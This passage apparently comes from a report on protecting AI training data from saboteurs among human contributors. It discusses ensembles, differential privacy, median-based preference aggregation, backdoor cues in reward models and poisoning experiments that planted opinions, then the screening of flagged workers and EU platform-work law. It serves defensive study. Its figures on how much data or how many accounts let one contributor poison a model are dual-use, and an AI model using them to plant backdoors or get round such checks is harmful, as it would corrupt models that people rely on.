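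Some of the guarantees may also have come from unhelpful answers. Models with little training data often fell back on the same stock refusal, and an answer that all the models agree on is hard for an attacker to change. In a separate experiment on choosing software tools, a group of 500 models, each trained on 100 examples, picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. The typical result was safe against changes to 0.5% of the data. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, and running them all at once would require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the group six times faster but reduced its accuracy to 54%.

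### Adding noise to hide each person's effect

Differential privacy offers another guarantee. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced it in 2006 so that organisations could publish statistics without revealing whether any one person's data were included. If nobody can tell from a model whether a person took part, that person can't have changed it much.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's entire contribution. Training is differentially private at the level of the person if, for every possible set of outcomes S,

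P(outcome in S with D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S with D′) + δ

Here ε limits the person's effect, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose a fault would appear in 1% of training runs without the saboteur's data. If ε is 1, the saboteur can raise that to at most 2.7%, ignoring δ. If ε is 5, the limit is above 100%, so it gives no protection. Each additional saboteur multiplies the limit again, so three of them could raise the chance of the fault to 20% if ε is 1.

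To achieve this, the developer works out how each person's data would change the model at each training step. It shrinks any change above a set size, averages the changes and adds random noise. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change one person can make. For example, if n people each give a rating between 0 and 1, replacing one person's rating can move the average by at most 1/n, so noise with a typical size of 1/(nε) is enough. With ε = 1, that is 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 people and 1 point for 100, but 33 points for three pharmacists. Training a language model takes many steps, each of which uses up part of the allowance, so the noise has to be larger than in this example.

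Many systems apply differential privacy to each item instead of each person. That would give little protection here, because a contributor with 1,000 items could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^(1000ε). Training a reward model with person-level privacy also protects the main model, unless the main model learns from the same person's work in another way, such as from demonstrations.

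### Protecting preference training

One idea for protecting preference data is to reward only answers that different groups of people like. A developer could train a separate reward model on each group's choices and give each answer the lowest score it gets from any of them. A saboteur in one group then can't make a harmful answer score well if another group's model scores it badly. But the saboteur can still block a good answer by pushing their own group's score for it very low.

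The median is harder to manipulate than the average. Suppose five contributors' choices imply that they value politeness at 0.9, 1.0, 1.05, 1.1 and 1.2. If a saboteur at −20 replaces the third, the average falls from 1.05 to −3.16, but the median falls only to 1.0. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) develops a method of this kind, which estimates what each person values, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty in the estimates.

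They were responding to a weakness in methods that combine many people's preferences. They proved that one contributor can make an existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by strategically exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. Contributors could also manipulate a method that tries to please the least satisfied among them. With k contributors, any method under which lying never benefits anyone can, in the worst case, produce a result whose average benefit to them is at most 1/k that of the best possible result. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

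The median method avoids this limit by making further assumptions about the possible models and by tolerating a small benefit from lying. It also needs a lot of data. With k people, n comparisons from each person and d features, one term in the upper bound on its losses grows like k√(d/n). For ten people and ten features, this term falls below 1 only when each person makes more than 1,000 comparisons. For a thousand people and the same ten features, each person must make more than ten million. These figures ignore constants, and the method may do better in practice than in the worst case. Removing the benefit of lying doesn't stop a saboteur who sincerely wants a harmful model, because they can do damage by reporting their real preferences. The median protects against them only because it ignores extreme values.

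A simpler approach is to assume that some recorded choices are wrong. If p is the reward model's probability that a contributor prefers A, and q is the assumed chance that a choice was reversed, the developer trains the model to predict

P(recorded choice is A) = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p)

Suppose the model gives A a 99.3% chance of being better and a contributor picks B. In ordinary training, that choice pulls on the model with 99% of the greatest possible strength. Setting q to 10% cuts the pull to 5%. Random mistakes and general degradation therefore have much less influence once the model has learned from enough honest work. The method protects less against a backdoor, because the model's prediction is uncertain when the cue appears. If p is 50%, setting q to 10% only reduces the pull from 50% to 40%. Methods like this usually treat the data as a single pool, so Konstantinov and colleagues'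 warning about pooling also applies to them.

Finally, the developer can collect the data for the reward model and the demonstrations for the main model from different people. In the experiments on planting opinions about companies and refugees, Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank answers from a corrupted main model. The reward model rarely picked the planted opinion until most of the answers contained it. They also estimated that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would need the main model to already express the opinion in more than about 5% of its answers. This defense requires little beyond keeping two groups of contributors apart. However, the test was an approximation, because they didn't retrain the main model on the clean reward model's choices. Developers also can't use this defense with DPO, which has no reward model.

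### What happens to the nurse who is right?

The main objection to limiting each person's influence is that it also silences rare expertise and minority views. If a nurse correctly rejects a reassuring medical answer, the two laypeople on her panel can outvote her. If a project has three pharmacists and trains a separate model on each of 20 groups, at least 17 models will learn nothing from a pharmacist and can outvote the rest. Noise large enough to hide one pharmacist's effect would probably also hide what all three know. Taking the median discards a concern that only a few people have, even if they are right. Honest dissenters avoid an accusation under these methods, but their views are no better protected than under filters that exclude them.

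A cap on each contributor's ratings can limit one person's influence without suppressing a minority opinion. If 30% of contributors find a joke offensive, they still supply about 30% of the ratings under a cap. With majority voting, their view wins only 22% of the time in panels of three and 16% in panels of five. The developer can avoid that loss by keeping every rating instead of only the verdict, but it then gives up the protection of the vote.

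The developer can also send medical questions only to people with medical training, so that the nurse's panel consists of other nurses. This protects expertise that several contributors share. It also gives each of them more influence, because fewer people can outvote a saboteur or hide the saboteur's effect.

It is better to let someone with rare knowledge give her reasons. If the nurse can point to a drug's official safety information, the developer can check it and add the correct answer to the trusted set. Her knowledge then reaches the model, while a saboteur's false claim would probably fail the same check. Checking takes an expert's time and works only when there is evidence to check, so it helps less with minority views about tone or taste.

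None of these replies fully answers the objection. A guarantee that no single person can corrupt an answer also prevents any single person from correcting one. Strict limits make most sense for behaviour that many contributors can judge, such as refusing to help with violence. For specialist subjects, looser limits and more expert checking are probably safer.

### When the developer still has to know who did it

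A limit on each person works only if the developer can tell people apart, but its records list accounts, and one person may hold several. A saboteur with 30 accounts would reach about 16 of 20 groups on average, which is enough to control the vote. The developer therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person. This is a form of identification, but it applies to everyone before anyone is suspected.

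Reviewers who edit other people's demonstrations can also defeat the limits, because their edits may affect every group unless the developer confines each reviewer to one. A panel gives no protection against a bad grading rule that one person wrote alone. Researchers with access to the training programs, like Tian at ByteDance, can bypass all these defences.

Limits are also weaker against someone who can keep trying. If a saboteur has a 2.7% chance of planting a fault in one model and works on 12 models, the chance of succeeding at least once is 28%. The saboteur may also learn from failures, recruit others or move to a job with more influence. A developer can keep one person's bad work from spoiling a model without identifying them, but has to know who they are to end their access.

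## What should happen after a contributor is flagged?

A developer that wants to end a saboteur's access starts with a list of flagged people, nearly all of them innocent, and can shorten it by testing them again. Suppose again that one of 10,000 contributors is a saboteur, and that the developer has three independent tests, each of which catches 90% of saboteurs and flags 1% of innocent people. Everyone takes the first test, only those it flags take the second, and those flagged by both take the third.

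| | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that the saboteur is still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | – | – | 0.01% |
| After the first test | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| After the second | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| After the third | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

By Bayes' rule, each failed test multiplies the odds of guilt by 90, so three failed tests raise them from 1:9,999 to about 73:1. The 0.01 in the last row means that if 100 developers each held such an inquiry, about one of them would find an innocent person who failed every test. But requiring three failures also means the developer misses the saboteur 27% of the time instead of 10%.

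Doctors screen for cancer the same way, as the National Research Council points out. They start with a cheap scan and do a biopsy only if the scan looks abnormal. The alternative is to act on a failure in any one of the tests. With these three tests, that would catch the saboteur 99.9% of the time but also flag 297 innocent people.

Anyone who passes the first test isn't checked again, so it makes sense to set that test to flag more people. If it caught 99% of saboteurs and flagged 5% of innocent contributors, the expected number of innocent people on the list would be 500 after the first test, 5 after the second and 0.05 after the third. The saboteur would be flagged by all three tests 80% of the time, and someone flagged by all three would still be 94% likely to be guilty.

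The second and third tests add few comparisons to the total because so few people reach them. If honest contributors disagree with a trusted reference answer 27% of the time, a test this accurate needs about 53 comparisons per person to catch someone who reverses half their choices. For 10,000 people, that is 530,000 comparisons. The second and third tests add about 5,400, so the developer can make them much more thorough than the first without greatly increasing the total.

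### Why three tests may be worth only one

The arithmetic fails if whatever made an innocent person fail the first test also makes them fail the next. Suppose 50 of the 100 innocent people on the first list were unlucky, and the other 50 have a lasting reason for their odd records, such as an unpopular but sincere opinion. Each of those 50 has a 90% chance of failing each later test, so about 45 fail the second test and 41 also fail the third. Someone who has failed all three tests is then less than 2% likely to be the saboteur, compared with 99% in the table.

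The second test has to be one that the innocent reasons for failing the first don't affect, so collecting more ratings of the same kind won't help. If the first test measures agreement with other contributors, the second could be a specialist's check of whether the disputed answers are true. A nurse who rejects reassuring medical answers will keep failing tests of agreement, but she will pass the specialist's check if she is right. The third test could be a search for causes outside the person, such as a misleading instruction or a fault in the rating software.

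The reviewers must also be independent of one another. The National Research Council notes that polygraph examiners who see earlier verdicts tend to agree with them, which makes the test look more reliable but probably makes the final decision less accurate. A second reviewer should therefore not know what the first one decided.

Each test also needs work that played no part in the flag. An honest contributor might, through bad luck, disagree with the reference in 39 of 100 comparisons, when 27 would be normal. Only about 1% of honest contributors would do that badly by chance. In her next 100 comparisons she disagrees 27 times, which gives no reason to suspect her. But if the developer combines the two sets, she has 66 disagreements in 200. An honest contributor would have that many less than 4% of the time, so the new work seems to confirm the flag even though it was normal.

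A flagged contributor can be retested on past work that the screening didn't use. This avoids relying on future work, since a saboteur who has finished the sabotage or senses suspicion may behave honestly from then on. Before screening starts, the developer can split everyone's record at random, screen one part and lock the rest away. The locked part has to cover the same subjects, or the retest will miss someone who corrupted only the answers about one drug. The main obstacle is that three tests of 53 comparisons need 159 in total, and many contributors may never make that many.

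The 99% is the probability of sabotage only if the tests can also rule out honest mistakes. Ratings alone can't do that, so at least one stage has to look for evidence of intent.

The rules for weighing a flag against other evidence should be written before anyone is flagged. The National Research Council could not find written standards at any US agency for weighing polygraph results against other evidence. When it asked the Department of Energy for its manual, officials first said it was restricted and later said it was unfinished.

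### Matching the response to the evidence

A developer can respond to a flag by setting the person's data aside, checking their new work more closely, pausing their work with pay, removing them, or accusing them publicly. Each step harms an innocent person more than the one before and tends to prevent less further damage, because the earlier steps have already prevented most of it.

As with the threshold for a flag, the odds of guilt must exceed the harm a response would do to an innocent person divided by the extra harm it would prevent if the person is guilty. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the required evidence rises. They use a scale on which an undetected saboteur does 1,000 units of harm.

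| Action | Harm if the person is innocent | Extra harm prevented if guilty | Minimum probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the data aside | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Check new work more closely | 2 | 300 | 0.7% |
| Pause with pay | 10 | 150 | 6% |
| Remove from the project | 500 | 45 | 92% |
| Accuse publicly | 5,000 | 5 | 99.9% |

With these figures, one failed test justifies the first two actions, two justify a pause and three justify removal. No result in the example justifies a public accusation. A saboteur whose data is out of the training set and whose work is on hold can do little more damage, so removal prevents little additional harm. A developer that compared removal with doing nothing would wrongly credit removal with preventing nearly all 1,000 units of harm, and would dismiss people once the probability that they were saboteurs reached about 33%.

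Setting data aside should mean keeping it out of training during the inquiry. The developer should still pay for it, since a flag doesn't show that the work was bad and withholding pay would be a punishment. For most contributors the loss of data hardly matters, but if the flagged person is one of three pharmacists, the project may lose a third of its evidence about a drug. In that case an expert should read the work promptly, because leaving it out could silence an honest dissenter without anyone ever accusing her.

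Pausing contributors with pay becomes affordable if the developer waits for the second test. The median worker in the survey by the Communications Workers of America had 29 paid hours a week at $15 an hour, or $435 a week. At that rate, a two-week pause would cost about $88,000 for everyone who fails the first test, but about $1,600 for the average of 1.8 people who remain after the second.

A suspension also needs an end date. The National Research Council cites a commission's report that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers in "practical suspension", some of them for years, and badly damaged morale. Contributors may not even know they have been suspended. In the survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, so someone whose tasks stop may think that little work is available that week.

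Removing a contributor for sabotage should require evidence of a deliberate act as well as a high probability from the tests. A company can stop giving work to someone whose answers are consistently poor based only on a fair comparison with people who did the same tasks. But it shouldn't call that person a saboteur if it has shown only that the work was bad.

Passing a contributor's name to other data companies belongs near the bottom of the table, because being on a shared blacklist may cut them off from all work of this kind. If there is real evidence of a crime, the developer can go to the police, who can obtain records the developer can't.

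The process should also include a way to clear people. If someone passes the second test, the developer should return their data to the training set and not count the old flag against them in the next screening. This matters more if the developer repeats the screening every month, because a supervisor who sees two or three old flags against someone might assume that person is hiding something.

### How much should the accused person know?

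The company has good reasons to keep the early stages of an inquiry quiet. A saboteur who learns of it can stop, warn accomplices or work out which patterns attract attention. Secrecy also protects innocent contributors. If they hear that they are under suspicion, they will worry for nothing, and their colleagues may remember the suspicion after the company has dropped it.

But the contributor may be the only person who knows the innocent explanation. She may have followed an old version of the instructions, or know of a drug warning that the reviewers missed. Other kinds of app work provide some evidence of how often accusations fail. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of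 those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts, and ride-hailing and delivery companies may judge people differently from AI developers. Still, accusations that fail this often are a poor basis for ending someone's income.

The contributor's interest in knowing the case against her and the developer's interest in keeping its test secret conflict less than they seem to, because they matter most at different times. While the developer is only rereading old work, nothing has happened to her, and telling her would do little good. Once she is about to lose work or money, she needs to know the case, but not how the statistical test works. The developer can show her the disputed answers, perhaps mixed with undisputed ones so that she can't infer what raised the flag, and ask why she gave them.

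A clever saboteur will have a plausible explanation ready, so a flagged contributor's explanation is useful mainly when somebody can check it. For example, they can check whether an old instruction existed or look up a drug warning. When the dispute is about tone or taste, there may be nothing to check, and the developer will have to accept the uncertainty.

Reviewers on OpenAI's projects must keep their reasons secret. That rule makes sense while they are gathering evidence, but it should no longer apply when the flagged contributor is about to lose their job.

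### How companies treat accused contributors now

Public evidence about current practice is patchy, and most of it concerns cheating, since companies rarely report sabotage. Cox reported that Mercor's policy is to remove contributors immediately once it confirms they used AI. That policy can be no fairer than the standard Mercor uses to confirm AI use.

The petition *Stop Outlier AI (Scale AI) from Withholding Earned Wages from Contractors* claims that Outlier, an AI training platform owned by Scale AI, closed the accounts of hundreds of contractors around the world without warning, explanation or any way to appeal, and that they lost money they had already earned. The petition gives only the contractors' side and doesn't show how many of the closures were mistaken. If the claims are accurate, the company combined removal with a fine and gave the contractors no chance to respond.

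The best-documented failure also happened at Scale AI. In June 2025, Business Insider found that the company had left project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Ticong (2025) summarised the findings in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through 'Incredibly Janky' Document*. Spreadsheets listed contractors' personal email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Scale AI told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from its systems.

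Scale AI had in effect publicly accused people, probably unintentionally and without the evidence such an accusation needs. Other files named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned", so it knew that some of its suspicions had been wrong. Anyone with the link could edit some of the documents, so in principle a stranger could have added a name to a list of cheats or removed one, which makes the lists poor evidence even for internal use.

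A flag may also point to the wrong person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which people with American or European accounts hire someone in another country, usually in the Global South, to do the work, and the two split the pay. If the hidden worker corrupts the data, the company will accuse the account's owner, who broke the rules by hiring out the work but may know nothing about the sabotage. If the hidden worker is innocent and the company closes the account, that worker has no standing to appeal because they never officially worked for the company.

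### What European law requires

The European Union has rules for some of these decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets minimum rights for people who get work through digital labour platforms. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a person's account. Restricting an account includes limiting access to tasks, so a company can't avoid the rule by sending someone no work. When an automated system has made or supported such a decision, or a decision to refuse payment for finished work, the platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person with real authority, and can ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to reply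 in writing.

If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't be corrected. But a worker who asks for a review on day 10 may not get a reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline for correcting the mistake.

The directive also limits secrecy. By a contributor's first working day, the platform must explain which data its automated systems use, the main factors in their decisions, how much each factor counts, and the grounds on which it may suspend someone. A saboteur could learn something from this. The duty to give written reasons seems to apply only when an automated system played some part, so a company might argue that it owes no statement to a contributor whom a human reviewer flagged without one.

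Other provisions restrict how a developer can look for evidence of intent. A platform may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or data about their emotional state, or to infer their political opinions or union membership. So it can't scan private messages for a plan to sabotage a model, though such a message would be some of the strongest evidence possible, and it can't score people for resentment. These limits seem reasonable despite the lost evidence, because so many contributors share a grievance that a search for resentful people would mostly find innocent ones.

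The directive also bars platforms from identifying someone by comparing their face, or other biometric data, with a database of many people. Platforms may still compare a person's data with that same person's earlier record, where other law allows it. A developer could therefore confirm that the right person is using an account, which would help against account-sharing, but couldn't search everyone's faces for a saboteur who had returned under a new name.

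### Which contributors the directive covers

The directive applies wherever the platform is based, as long as the person does the work in the EU. Someone in Italy who rates chatbot answers for an American company is covered if that company counts as a digital labour platform. It must provide a service at least partly online and at a customer's request, organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The introduction to the directive mentions platforms that split work into small online tasks, "such as tagging", which is close to what many contributors do. It also refers to platforms that are their own customers, so a developer that recruits contributors directly might be covered.

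Freelancers get the rights to a human decision, written reasons and review, though not all the rights of employees. People who work through a subcontractor must have the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, which matters because the industry has so many intermediaries. The rules on reasons and review don't cover "business users", a term from an earlier regulation on online marketplaces. That regulation concerns traders who sell to consumers, so the exception probably doesn't affect someone whose work goes to an AI company.

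The directive does not protect contributors outside the EU, including everyone in the American survey and any hidden worker in Kenya or India who uses a European account. Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify a new International Labour Organization treaty on platform work, which would set a minimum standard worldwide.

Most people in the EU are still waiting as well. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, EUobserver). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into law, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Eight, including Germany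 and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a different directive. A contributor in a country without a national law generally can't use the directive against a private company, because directives bind governments first.

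### The data-protection rule that already applies

Contributors in those countries do have some protection under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies directly in every member state. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, summarizes the rule as barring companies from letting an algorithm alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life. There are exceptions, but even then the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The Platform Work Directive is stricter because it requires a human to make the decision, whether or not the worker objects.

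In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million under the rule on automated decisions and the duty to inform people about the use of their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The authority found that Uber had not properly informed the drivers or given them adequate human review. Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

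A developer that closed contributors' accounts whenever a fraud score crossed a threshold would be doing much the same thing as Uber did to its drivers, even though the work is very different. The size of Uber's fine should get companies' attention, but the slow process is less encouraging for a worker who has lost their income. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) records that the French regulator received the drivers' complaint in 2020, six years before the fine.

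Human review does not guarantee a better decision either. If a manager receives the 101 names from the first test, sees the same scores that the software used, and approves every closure, the review has added no evidence, and each contributor on the list is still more than 99% likely to be innocent. The directive helps prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to overrule them, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. But to decide better than the software, reviewers also need time, the contributor's explanation, and work that the first test did not examine.
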